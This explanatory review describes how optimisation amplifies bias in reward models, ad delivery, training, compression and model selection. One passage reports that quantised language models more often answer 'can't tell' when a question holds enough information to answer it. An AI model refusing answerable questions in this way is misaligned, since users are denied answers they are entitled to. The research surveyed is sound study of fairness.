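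Fein and colleagues also found that a correction can reverse a bias. An older reward model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove this preference, penalised length so heavily that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A search with one of these models would select answers that are too short, and this effect would grow with the number of candidates.

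Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and some of the reward model's preferences come from that language model rather than from human raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models built from Google's Gemma with others built from Meta's Llama. One developer had trained both kinds on the same human judgements. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom". A developer who balances the human judgements can therefore still end up with a biased reward model.

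### Do reward models favour some groups of people?

The results on bold text, length, flattery and a preference for freedom show that search amplifies what a scorer favours. They can't show that scorers favour some groups of people over others, because none of these is a demographic trait. A smaller set of studies tests whether scorers do.

Much of the evidence comes from image generators. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied a method that adjusts the generator's random starting noise, step by step, to raise the reward. They began with pictures of people from particular groups and used prompts that didn't mention race or gender. After optimisation with either of two popular reward models, ImageReward and HPS, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the pictures of Black people as White. With ImageReward, it also labelled more than 39% of the women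 as men.

Another reward model, PickScore, made pictures more sexual. The share of pictures that a filter flagged as unsafe for work rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

A classifier can mistake a change in lighting for a change in race, so the 80% figure may be too high. But Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored sets of pictures that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown, and HPS and ImageReward generally ranked the White versions highest. The optimisation therefore moved the pictures towards what the reward models already scored highly. The scores for pictures of people at work also followed the share of women in each occupation in US employment statistics, which suggests that the reward models give typical pictures higher scores.

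The same pattern appears in video generators, and it starts in the human preference data. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found that two widely used datasets of human preferences favoured pictures of White people. The reward models trained on these datasets favoured White people more strongly, and passed that preference on to the video generators tuned with them. Tuning also made the generators produce more people of whichever gender the reward model preferred.

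For text, most of the evidence is about the scores themselves. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the preferences of seven reward models with the survey answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models differed in how well they matched public opinion overall, but ranking the groups by agreement gave a similar order for each model (average rank correlation 0.67). The models agreed most closely with people from the South and people with less formal education. Telling a reward model to answer as a member of another group made almost no difference. Most of the data date from 2024, so the order may differ for newer reward models.

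Agreement between the models matters because errors that differ between scorers can partly cancel out. In the hiring model in *Decision System Engineering*, giving three interviewers independent biases instead of a shared one roughly halved the skew at a typical employer and removed it in the total across employers. Reward models that rank groups in the same order are more like interviewers with a shared bias, so averaging several of them, or letting each company choose its own, would do less to help the lowest-ranked groups.

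The seven models had much less in common on stereotypes. Some favoured the stereotyped answer, while others favoured the answer that there was not enough information. The same search could therefore make one system more stereotyped and another more evasive.

Dialect produces an even less consistent pattern. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems and correct answers, with the questions written in both standard American English and African American English. On problems about algorithms, scores averaged 0.43 higher when the question was in standard English. On logic and planning problems, they were 0.08 and 0.14 higher when it was in African American English, and on mathematics there was no significant difference. All of the differences were small compared with the variation between problems. Further training of the underlying model also reversed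 the preference in one group of reward models, which favoured standard English by 0.41 when built from a basic Llama model and African American English by 0.19 when built from a version that had also been trained to follow instructions.

These gaps would not necessarily affect best-of-n, because the experiment changed the dialect of the question, and all the candidates answer the same question. If the dialect lowers every candidate's score by 0.43, the same candidate still wins. The ideal result of RLHF would not change either, because it depends only on differences in score between answers to one prompt. A speaker of African American English would get worse answers only if the dialect also changed how the reward model ranks the answers, which the experiment did not test. When single words of the dialect appeared in the answer instead, the reward models scored them higher than standard English.

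A direct test would measure the gap between groups with 1, 4, 16 and 64 candidates, using the same model and scorer each time. None of these studies ran one. Abdel Magid and colleagues come closest, but they compare pictures before and after optimisation and don't count candidates. The closest text study is the translation experiment by Saunders and colleagues, but its final selection step favoured the correct gender, so extra candidates helped. For language models, then, the claim that more candidates widen demographic gaps is a reasonable inference from a proof about selection, measurements of formatting and flattery, and evidence that scorers treat groups differently. The size of the effect is unknown.

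### A search over millions of people

Online advertising has used this kind of search on people for years. An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, a budget and a goal, such as clicks. Each time Facebook can show an ad to someone in that audience, it runs an auction in which an ad is more likely to win if the system predicts that the person will respond to it. From the advertiser's side, the system searches a huge audience for the small fraction most likely to click.

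Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through Optimization*, tested who ends up in that fraction. They bought ads with the same audience and budget, and changed only the text, picture and link. Facebook reports the gender of the people who see an ad, but not their race. Ali and colleagues therefore built audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which list race, and chose white voters from some regions and Black voters from others. They could then tell viewers' race from Facebook's report of where an ad appeared. They repeated the ads with the regions swapped, so that local differences would not distort the result.

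The job ads covered eleven occupations and linked to real listings, and the advertiser requested the same audience for every ad. In the most extreme cases, the audience reached was 90% male and 72% white for lumber industry jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs.

Viewers might have caused the skew, for example if men clicked on the lumber ads more often and the system learned from their clicks. To check this, Ali and colleagues made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank space but Facebook's software could still read the image. The invisible pictures produced nearly the same gender skew as the visible ones. At least part of the skew therefore came from a prediction the system made about the picture before it had any evidence of who would click on it.

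The audit gives less clear evidence about the effect of a wider or narrower search, because the number of people selected, the cost of reaching them and their predicted interest all change together in a live auction. A larger budget buys more views, so the system has to go further down its ranking of likely clickers. Ali and colleagues found that the share of men fell as the budget rose, but they attribute this to price, since other advertisers compete harder to reach women and a small budget therefore reaches mostly men.

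The audit also couldn't show whether the skew reflected people's qualifications. If more men than women are qualified to work in the lumber industry, an accurate system might show men the ad more often. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) addressed this in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* by comparing ads for jobs that need the same qualifications at companies with different gender mixes. One pair of ads was for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers are men, and at Instacart, where most are women. Facebook showed the Instacart ad to relatively more women, which a difference in qualifications can't explain. The same test found no such skew on LinkedIn, so a large advertising system doesn't have to produce one.

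By then Facebook had already changed its rules under a March 2019 legal settlement, in which it agreed to stop advertisers from targeting ads for housing, jobs and credit by age, gender or postcode. This limited advertisers' choices, but the delivery system could still search within the remaining audience, and the skew that Imana and colleagues measured came from delivery.

In a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Facebook's parent company, Meta, agreed to change how it delivers ads. Its Variance Reduction System, launched for housing ads in January 2023, compares the sex and estimated race of the people who have seen an ad with those of the people eligible to see it. The system adjusts the ad's bids while the ad is running. In a 2024 audit of education ads, which the settlement did not cover, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann found that Meta showed ads from for-profit colleges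 to an audience with a larger share of Black users than the audience for ads from comparable public universities.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's new system in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. The system reduced the differences between groups, but it also raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. The settlement counts how often an ad appears, not how many different people see it, and would allow Meta to close a gap by showing the ad less often to the group that had been seeing it more. Imana and colleagues also tried their own simpler method, which showed the ads to more people in every group and cost advertisers less than Meta's system.

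## When does training itself amplify bias?

Training is a search for the parameters with the lowest average error, whereas decoding, best-of-n and ad auctions search with a model that already exists. Each example counts equally towards that average, so a group that supplies 10% of the examples has only 10% of the weight.

### Why average error favours the larger group

Suppose a hospital has records of 900 patients from group A and 100 from group B, and the same disease causes different symptoms in the two groups. A rule based on chest pain misdiagnoses 5% of group A and 60% of group B. A rule based on fatigue misdiagnoses 15% of group A and 10% of group B. If the model has to use one rule for everyone, training picks the chest pain rule because it produces 105 wrong diagnoses, while the fatigue rule produces 145. The chest pain rule does worse than a coin toss in group B. Training would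 pick the fatigue rule only if group B made up more than a sixth of the patients.

A flexible model can avoid this compromise by relying on chest pain in one group and fatigue in the other, but it may not learn to do so before training stops. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, study how long this takes. They split the average error into a majority part and a minority part. In their simplest example, the model has a single parameter x. The majority's part is x²/2, which is smallest at 0, and the minority's part is δ(x − c)²/2, which is smallest at c. The factor δ is small because the minority has few examples. The total error is smallest at

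x = δc / (1 + δ)

If δ is 0.01, this is about 0.01c, so the best compromise almost ignores the minority.

Bachoc and colleagues prove a similar result for a broad class of models. When the imbalance is strong, each solution for the full data lies close to one that fits only the majority. Training can reach this area and then slow drastically, because each further step barely changes the average error. In an image classifier with a 3% minority, the parameters of the two solutions differed by only 0.6% of their overall size, but training took 469 passes through the data to get from one to the other.

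Bachoc and colleagues also trained a model to predict income from US census data in which high-income women made up 3% of the examples. A model could get all of these women wrong and still be 97% accurate. Theirs took about five times as long to reach 90% accuracy on these women as to reach 90% overall. A developer who watches only overall accuracy would probably stop training long before then. However, the researchers mostly measured accuracy on the training data, so some of the late improvement may come from memorising individual women, which would not help with new ones. Instead of training for longer, developers can give the smaller group's errors more weight, though this has problems of its own.

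### Planting a bias to see if it grows

Training can also amplify a skew when the groups are the same size. Hall and colleagues showed this with small pictures of clothes, animals and everyday objects. They randomly assigned each kind of picture to one of two classes and trained a model to tell the classes apart. They also split the pictures into two groups, inverted and not inverted, and made inversion more common in one class than in the other. In one setting, they inverted 20% of the pictures in one class and 80% in the other. Inversion has nothing to do with what a picture shows, so the model could use it only as a shortcut.

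The models consistently amplified the skew when inversion was partly correlated with class. They could not do so when inversion was unrelated to class, because there was no skew to amplify, or when it matched the class perfectly, because the skew could not grow. Hall and colleagues then varied one part of the training at a time.

| What varied | Effect on amplification | Suggested explanation |
|---|---|---|
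| Model size and flexibility | High in the smallest models, lowest in the middle, higher again in the largest | Small models can detect only the easy clue, while large ones use it to become more confident |
| Amount of training data | Low with very little data, highest in the middle, lower again with more | With very little data the model doesn't learn the skew, and with plenty it learns the classes |
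| Stage of training | Highest early on, then falling, with a slight rise at the end | The model learns the easy clue first |
| Overconfidence (being right less often than the model's stated confidence) | Fell as overconfidence rose in small models, but rose with it in large ones | Only a weak link |

Higher accuracy did not reliably mean less amplification. During training, amplification mostly fell as accuracy rose. But making models deeper or wider kept improving accuracy even after amplification had started to rise again. Regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small, also affected accuracy and amplification differently. A developer who tuned the penalty for accuracy alone would set it to 0.00019, just over a third of the 0.00052 that minimised amplification.

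Amplification appeared mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class. A model trained to spot inverted pictures was right 96% of the time even on the harder image collection, so inversion was easy to recognise. Early in training, the models did well on pictures that fitted the planted pattern and badly on those that didn't, which suggests they were classifying by inversion. To test this, Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the model had to detect inversion and the kind of picture defined the group. Early training then reduced the skew.

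Another test used two overlaid pictures, one showing the class and the other the group, and varied how visible each was. The models reduced the skew when the group picture was faint. The measure of amplification began to rise once the group picture was more visible than the class picture, and turned positive as the class picture faded.

This may help explain the cooking pictures, since a person's gender is often easier to see in a photograph than what they are doing. It is hard to check in a real system, because measuring how easily a model can recognise race or gender may require building a model that predicts them, which many developers want to avoid. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that the evidence comes from classifiers in controlled settings. They add that no known training method makes an image generator show a chosen share of women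 in each occupation, and setting that share in the training images is not enough.

### Many weak clues

A model can favour one answer even when both answers are equally common in its data. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) uses "bias" to mean that a model gives an answer more often than that answer is correct, regardless of which people the cases concern. Some of this bias is unavoidable when the inputs give little information about the answer, as in the nurse example. Suppose 75% of cases belong to one class, the inputs in each class follow a bell curve, and the averages of the two classes are half a standard deviation apart. By the paper's formula, the most accurate rule gives the majority answer 99% of the time.

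The avoidable part of bias amplification comes from gradient descent, the step-by-step method that adjusts the parameters in most modern training. When training data are scarce, gradient descent gives too much weight to inputs, or features, that are only slightly informative. If most of these weak features point to the same answer, the extra weight adds up and the model gives that answer too often.

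Leino and colleagues showed this with simulated data in which both answers were equally common, so the best possible classifier would have had no bias. The trained classifiers still favoured the answer that had more weak features pointing to it. The bias grew with the number of weak features. It shrank with more training data, and also when the features became so noisy that the classifiers learned to ignore them.

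This can be consistent with the low amplification that Hall and colleagues found in very small datasets, because the two studies measured different things. A model with too little data may fail to learn that a group and a class go together but still give one answer too often overall.

The remedy is to remove the weak features. Leino and colleagues measure how much each feature influences the model's output, keep those with the strongest influence in each direction, and set the weights of the rest to zero. They choose the number to keep that gives the least bias without increasing the error on the training data.

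In a network that predicted whether a celebrity's photograph was labelled "attractive", this cut the bias from 7.7% to 0.2% and raised accuracy from 79.6% to 79.9%. On a prostate cancer dataset, it cut the bias from 47.3% to 10.0% and raised accuracy from 53% to 90%.

The remedy barely helped on some other datasets, including data that Leino and colleagues simulated with a thousand weak features. There the bias fell only from 24.1% to 23.6%, while a standard penalty that pushes small weights to zero reduced it to 5.7% but lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. These figures measure how often a model gives an answer, not who receives it, so they don't show whether the remedy would narrow a gap between groups of people.

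### A theory of when sharing a model widens the gap

Leino's simulations show one route to bias. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, developed a more general theory that covers model size, regularisation, group sizes and errors in the labels. They compare one model trained on two groups together with two models trained separately:

amplification = error gap between the groups with a shared model / error gap with separate models

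A value above 1 means that sharing a model makes the groups' errors more unequal. The baseline is therefore the error each group would get from its own model, rather than the skew in the recorded labels.

The theory uses a simple model that forms random combinations of the input features, then predicts the answer as a weighted sum of them. The number of combinations is the number of parameters, so it stands in for the size of a neural network. Each group has its own share of the data, spread of feature values, true relationship between features and answers, and label noise (random error in the recorded answers). Subramonian and colleagues derived the expected errors for very large datasets, and their simulations with only 400 examples closely matched the formulas.

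The effect of model size depends on the number of parameters and features per training example. With more features than examples, amplification peaks when the number of parameters equals the number of examples, because the model then has just enough parameters to fit every training example exactly, including its errors. Larger models amplify the gap less, but they still amplify it. In simulations with three quarters as many features as examples, models with more parameters than examples generally amplified the gap, while smaller ones generally reduced it.

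Regularisation and early stopping both bring the value close to 1. As the penalty weakens or training continues, large models amplify the gap more and small models reduce it more. For models with about as many parameters as training examples, the gap first shrinks and then grows, so it is smallest at an intermediate penalty or training time.

The finding about training time doesn't necessarily contradict what Hall and colleagues and Bachoc and colleagues observed, which was that their models did worst by the smaller or less typical group early in training. A value of 1 means only that the shared model is as unequal as the separate ones, and both could be very unequal at that stage.

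Amplification can occur even when the groups are the same size. Imbalance adds another problem if the smaller group has informative features that the larger one lacks. Subramonian and colleagues simulated this with a group that made up 10% of the data. The shared model learned too little about the extra features, and in some settings the smaller group's error stayed higher no matter how large the model was.

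The role of label noise is clearest in a limiting case with equally large groups and no regularisation. The information about group A is concentrated in a few features, while the information about group B is spread over many, which makes group B harder to learn. If c is the variance of the label noise in group B divided by that in group A, then

amplification → c / |c − 1|

| Label noise in group B relative to group A (c) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
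|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | 0.11 | 1 | 9 | infinite | 2 | 1.11 |

The amplification is infinite when the two groups have equally noisy labels, because the separate models then make equal errors and the formula divides by the difference between them, which is zero. The gap under a shared model is still finite. It opens because sharing a model reduces group A's error to zero, while the proof shows that group B's error is the same as with its own model. In this case sharing increases inequality without making either group worse off, which can't be seen from the ratio alone.

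Sharing a model can also help the group with worse labels. Subramonian and colleagues trained a neural network on handwritten digits coloured red or green at random, with wrong labels on 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. The gap between its error rates on the two colours was smaller than with separate networks, because it also learned to read green digits from the cleaner red labels. The general theory correctly predicted this reduction. The limiting formula would have predicted slight amplification, but it assumes that the groups' features differ greatly, and here they differed only in colour.

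### Do larger models amplify more?

Larger models do not generally amplify bias more than smaller ones. In theory, adding parameters can widen or narrow the gap, depending on the data and the regularisation. In experiments by Hall and colleagues, the smallest and largest models amplified bias more than those in between. Larger networks tended to learn about a minority sooner. When Bachoc and colleagues cut the number of pictures in one class to 1% of normal, a network with about 0.5 million parameters needed 450% more training to reach 90% accuracy on that class than to reach it overall, while one with 42 million needed 145% more. The networks also differed in design, so size may not account for the whole difference.

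Results for language models are mixed too. *CoBia* (2025) found no clear link between size and bias in Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and the 32-billion version did best. Among models that also process images, *Edu-MMBias* (2026) found that bias fell steadily with size in the LLaVA family, but peaked at 8 billion parameters in Qwen3-VL.

Small models can look unbiased because they fail to understand the question, and random guesses favour no group. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025) reports that bias scores on Spanish and Catalan questions generally rose with model size, but warns that small models' low scores don't mean they are free of bias. In *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026), Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker found that a model with 135 million parameters got 32% of three-option questions right, which is no better than guessing. Accuracy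 rose with size in all three model families they tested, but bias followed no simple trend.

The correlation between model size and bias also depends on how a test asks about groups. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) calculated 15 such correlations for questions that made a model choose between groups, and 9 were statistically significant. For questions about one group at a time, only 1 of 15 was. A preference may therefore show up only when the model has to choose.

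These language-model studies measure bias in the outputs without comparing it with bias in the training data, so they can't show whether training amplified it. Biderman and colleagues note that each stage of a language model's training could amplify, preserve or reduce a bias, and that nobody has traced the effect through all the stages. Some amplification may not come from training. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) kept trained image generators fixed and found that changing only the settings used to produce pictures could amplify or reduce a bias.

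### What compression does to small groups

Developers often compress a trained model so that it runs faster or fits on a phone. Pruning removes some of its parameters, and quantisation stores them with less precision. Both can reduce accuracy for a small group while hardly changing average accuracy. If a group makes up 2% of users and the model's accuracy for them falls from 80% to 60%, that lowers overall accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

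Compressing a model can amplify bias, but does not always do so. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) describes 2020 research on image models in which compression barely changed overall accuracy but caused many errors on under-represented examples. Later work found that moderate pruning need not increase bias, while heavy pruning widened the gaps for some protected groups.

In speech recognition, *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) reports that removing half the parameters of a large Whisper model widened the gap between Black and Asian speakers by 111%, the largest increase in the study. Quantising a smaller Whisper model raised the share of words it got wrong from 9.6% to 12.3% for Canadian accents and from 24.9% to 27.8% for African accents. The difference between the two groups grew slightly, from 15.3 to 15.5 percentage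 points. This still counts as a narrowing in the study because the ratio of the African rate to the Canadian rate fell from 2.6 to 2.3.

In language models, compression can change many individual answers while barely changing overall scores. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a study in which quantisation switched 5 to 13.6% of answers between right and wrong while overall accuracy fell by less than 2%. In another study it cites, up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased, and responses that the model had been unsure about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) found that large changes in opposite directions for particular subgroups could cancel out, leaving only a small change in the overall bias score.

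Measurements of bias can also differ depending on whether they use a model's probabilities or the text it writes. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that quantisation affected the probability of a "yes" similarly for every group, but increased disparities between groups in the text the models wrote.

A compressed model may also look fairer because it answers fewer questions. Paxton and colleagues compared 50 quantised versions of language models with the originals. Biased answers became less common in 26 versions, but 20 of those also answered "can't tell" more often when the question contained enough information to answer. In the most extreme case, the share of biased answers fell by 15 percentage points and the share of these unnecessary refusals rose by 16, while accuracy fell by less than half a point. The results also depended on the wording of the instructions.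 Across five wordings, quantisation changed the share of biased answers in the same direction for only 14 of the 50 versions.

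## Does trying more models make the chosen one less fair?

Developers usually train many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best on validation data, the examples they held back from training. When the score is accuracy alone, trying more models has no consistent effect on fairness, because the gap between groups depends on which of many similar models happens to score best. When the score also includes fairness, the search often finds a fairer model, but the improvement tends to be smaller for new people than it looked during the search.

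Hyperparameters are the settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the depth of a decision tree or the strength of regularisation. Hyperparameter search tries many combinations of these settings. Architecture search tries many structures for a neural network, varying, for example, the type and order of its layers. Automated machine learning, or AutoML, searches over whole pipelines, which can include data preparation, the kind of model and its hyperparameters. *Can Fairness be Automated?* (Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2023) explains that a basic AutoML system takes a dataset and a measure to optimise, and returns the pipeline that does best on that measure.

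### Equally accurate models

Models can be equally accurate but make different mistakes, which researchers call model multiplicity. Suppose a lender has ten applicants, five men and five women, and that three in each group would repay a loan. The four invented models below each make two mistakes, so all are 80% accurate.

| Model | Mistakes | Men approved | Women approved | Men's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
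| 1 | Approves a man who would default, rejects a woman who would repay | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 40 points |
| 2 | Rejects two women who would repay | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 40 points |
| 3 | Rejects a man and a woman who would repay | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 |
| 4 | Approves two women who would default | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | −40 points |

A search that scores only accuracy needs another rule to break the tie. Software that keeps the first model to reach the top score would return model 1, which approves twice as many men as women. A lender who wants to make as many loans as possible would take model 4, which favours women. A lender who wants no defaults would still have to choose between models 2 and 3. Each rejects two good customers, but one has a gap of 40 points and the other has none.

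There are 45 ways to make two mistakes about these ten people. Ten give men a 40-point lead, ten give women the same lead, and 25 produce no gap. Most of the possible models therefore treat the groups equally, but all 45 are equally accurate, so a developer choosing on accuracy has no reason to prefer one without a gap. Training tends to produce more errors in groups with less data, so real models don't spread their mistakes evenly over the possibilities.

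Two models rarely perform exactly equally. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, count two models as equivalent if their performance differs by less than a threshold that suits the application. They add that a stricter definition, such as one requiring both equal accuracy and equal false-positive rates, leaves fewer equivalent models but does not remove the problem.

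### How much depends on chance?

A developer who trains a neural network repeatedly with the same data and settings usually gets a different model each time, because training starts from random parameters and goes through the examples in a random order. Both depend on a number called the random seed. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Chang and colleagues, 2023) reports training a small network 50 times to predict income from US census data, with the same data and settings each time. The F1 score, which combines the share of high earners that the model finds with the share of its "high earner" predictions that are right, stayed within about 1 point of 79.5%. The gap between men and women, measured as the average of the differences in their true-positive and false-positive rates, ranged from roughly 6% to 9%. A developer could therefore appear to cut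 the gap by a third just by changing the seed.

Almost all of this variation came from the order of the examples. When Ganesh and colleagues fixed the order and changed the starting parameters, the gaps in different runs rose and fell together during training, with an average correlation of 0.94. When they fixed the starting parameters and changed the order, the correlation was 0.04. The examples a model had seen most recently strongly influenced the gap, and its predictions were least stable for under-represented groups.

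The gap also kept changing from one pass through the data to the next, long after accuracy had settled, so the choice of when to stop training can change it by accident too. These changes within a single run are about as informative as many separate runs, so researchers can measure the variation with less computation. This sensitivity also makes cheating easy. Ganesh and colleagues could narrow or widen the gap by arranging the order of the examples for one final pass, with little effect on overall performance, even in models trained with a method for reducing bias.

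### What does a search for accuracy do to fairness?

The evidence suggests that accuracy and fairness are only weakly related, so a longer search for accuracy need not steadily increase bias. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) trained 355 face recognition models, using 29 network architectures and two collections of photographs with equal numbers of men and women. For each photograph, they counted how many pictures of other people the model ranked as more similar to it than a picture of the same person. They compared the average count for men and women. Among models with error rates below 30%, the correlation between the error rate and this gender gap was 0.11 on one collection and 0.29 on the other. More accurate models were slightly fairer on average, but a developer who picked the most accurate one could still end up with a large gap.

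In *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML*, Simões and Correia (2026) tracked a search over many generations. In each generation, their system combines and alters the best pipelines in its population. When it scored pipelines only on predictive performance, performance rose from generation to generation while the fairness measures barely changed.

In *Fix Fairness, Don't Ruin Accuracy*, Nguyen, Biswas and Rajan (2023) took 16 published models with known bias and tuned them for accuracy with Auto-Sklearn, a widely used AutoML program. They assessed each model on four fairness measures, which gave 64 cases. Auto-Sklearn achieved a better balance of accuracy and fairness in 28 of them. In another 30, the tuned model was less fair and no more accurate than the original.

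### Searching for fairness as well

A search can reduce bias when fairness is part of its objective. Perrone, Donini and colleagues, in *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, adapted a standard method for choosing hyperparameters. Bayesian optimisation uses the results of earlier trials to decide what to try next, which saves time when each trial means training a model. Their version begins with five random combinations of settings and records the error and the gap between groups for each. It then fits two statistical models to these results, one to predict the error of an untried combination and one to predict its gap. The next combination to try is the one with the highest value of

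expected improvement in accuracy × probability that the gap is within the limit

Suppose one combination has a predicted improvement of 2 points but only a 10% chance of meeting the limit, while another has a predicted improvement of half a point and an 80% chance. Their scores are 0.2 and 0.4, so the method tries the second. It adds the result to its records and repeats until the budget runs out, then returns the most accurate model that met the limit.

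Perrone and colleagues tested this on census data with a limit of 5 percentage points on the difference in selection rates. In one run, ordinary Bayesian optimisation got stuck among accurate models that broke the limit and never found one that met it. Random search found one, but it was no more accurate than predicting a low income for everyone. The adapted search found an accurate model within the limit, and reached its best result five times as fast as random search.

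The gap can be reduced with little loss of accuracy. On data about reoffending, some settings for a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) reduced it from 13 points to 4, while accuracy fell only from 69% to 67%. The most important settings usually controlled regularisation, probably because stronger regularisation makes the model put less weight on the protected trait and on features that correlate with it. More regularisation isn't always fairer, though. Weerts and colleagues warn that too much can produce a model that fits only the majority.

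Dooley and colleagues used architecture search to look for fairer face recognition models. They allowed nine options for each of three operations in a network's repeating block, giving 729 possible architectures, and searched over these and the training settings together. The search aimed to reduce both the error rate and the gender gap. On one of two photo collections, the resulting model had an error rate of 3.66% and a gap of 0.23 pictures, compared with 3.56% and 0.27 for the best standard network. On the other, the searched models had lower error rates and smaller gender gaps than every standard model with an error rate under 10%. The searched models also had smaller gaps by race and age on other datasets, although the search had considered only gender.

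This may be partly because the new architecture stored less information about gender. A simple classifier could tell a person's gender from the last layer of the standard networks 86 to 91% of the time, but only 70% of the time from the last layer of the one found by search.

The most striking figure in the study needs more caution, because it was the best of many combinations and may be largely due to luck. When Dooley and colleagues added an existing correction, which randomly changes some training labels, the gap in one searched model fell from 2.18 to 0.03. The same correction more than doubled the gap in two other searched models, from 2.27 to 5.46 and from 1.96 to 4.50.

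### Repairing models and whole pipelines

Nguyen and colleagues built Fair-AutoML, a version of Auto-Sklearn that minimises

β × bias + (1 − β) × error

A larger β puts more weight on fairness. The program raises β in small steps as long as it can still find acceptable models. The study compares each repair with a crude method that replaces a growing share of the original model's predictions with a single answer, which reduces both bias and accuracy. A repair counts as successful only if it offers a better trade-off between the two than this method.

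Fair-AutoML repaired 60 of the 64 cases, compared with 28 for the accuracy-only search and 44 for the best of six existing corrections. The count of 60 is slightly inflated because Nguyen and colleagues ran four versions of the program, each with a different fairness measure in its objective, and counted a case if any version repaired it. If each version is judged only on the measure it optimised, the total is 58, still far more than the alternatives.

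A repair doesn't necessarily make a model better for its purpose. Four of the 16 models predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic, with sex as the protected trait. Women survived far more often than men, so a model that predicts similar survival rates for both must get some predictions wrong. For the random forest in this group, the repairs lowered accuracy by 10 to 13 points.

Most of this work changes only the model and its settings. Simões and Correia also let the search change the training data by dropping examples and features. They gave predictive performance 80% of the weight in the objective and fairness 20%. Across three datasets, they report that fairness improved by an average of 14.5%, while predictive performance fell by 9.4%. The fairness-aware pipelines used 36% less data and more often used simple models.

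The average combines very different results. On credit card data, the gap in selection rates shrank by 30%. On census data, it shrank by only 4%, and another measure, which compares the groups at every possible cutoff, got 8% worse. The share of target cases that the credit card models identified also fell from 37% to 26%. Some of the improvement may come from the models selecting fewer people overall, since lower selection rates leave less room for a gap between groups.

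### Why the fairest model looks less fair later

A measured gap is partly real and partly due to chance, because it depends on which people happen to be in the validation data. When a developer compares many models and keeps the one with the smallest measured gap, they tend to pick one whose gap looked smaller by chance, so its gap tends to be larger on new people.

Suppose every model has a true gap of 10 points, and chance shifts each measurement independently with a standard deviation of 2 points. The smallest of 100 such measurements is on average 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the chosen model appears to have a gap of 5 points, although its true gap is still 10. If the true gaps also vary between models, with a standard deviation of 2 points, some of the improvement is real.

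| Models tried | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's measured gap, if all models are equally fair | 10 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| Winner's true gap | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Winner's measured gap, if models really differ | 10 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| Winner's true gap | 10 | 7.8 | 6.5 |

In the second case, trying more models does make the chosen one fairer. But half of the apparent gain is luck, so the difference between the measured and true gaps also grows as more models are tried.

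Fairness measures are particularly vulnerable to chance variation because they depend on small groups. If a model selects half of a group, the standard error of its selection rate is 0.7 percentage points with 5,000 people and 7 points with 50. Overall accuracy is more stable because it uses everyone in the data. Weerts and colleagues note that a model that meets a fairness limit on validation data may break it on test data or in use.

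Comparing many small groups, by contrast, tends to overstate the largest gap between them, because chance pushes some groups' results unusually high or low. Simões and Correia compared every combination of age, race and sex in the census data and found a gap in error rates of 0.99 out of a possible 1. The fairness-aware search reduced it only to 0.97. Gaps this large probably come from combinations that contain very few people.

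The best protection is a third set of data that plays no part in training or choosing the model. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, used one to test how much of the improvement holds on new data. They trained 10,000 versions of each model by changing the random seed or resampling the training data. They sampled up to 100 versions at a time, kept the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on the second set, and measured its gap again on the third.

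On census data from about 49,000 people, the improvement carried over to new data. The chosen decision tree's gap was 4.5 points smaller than the average tree's. For random forests the reduction was only 0.6 to 1 point, but their predictive performance also improved slightly. On a German credit dataset with 1,000 people, none of the reductions was statistically significant. The chosen model was the fairest of the 100 on new data between 0.4% and 1.8% of the time, while a model picked at random would be the fairest 1% of the time. The German models also had small gaps before selection, so there was less room to reduce them.

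### Should companies have to search?

If a fairer model of equal quality usually exists, a company that never looked for one has a weaker excuse for the disparity. Black and colleagues build a legal argument on this. They describe three steps in a disparate impact case under US employment, housing and credit discrimination law. First, the person suing shows that a practice has worse results for a protected group. The company then defends the practice as necessary for its business. The person suing can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, a practice that serves the same purpose with less disparate impact.

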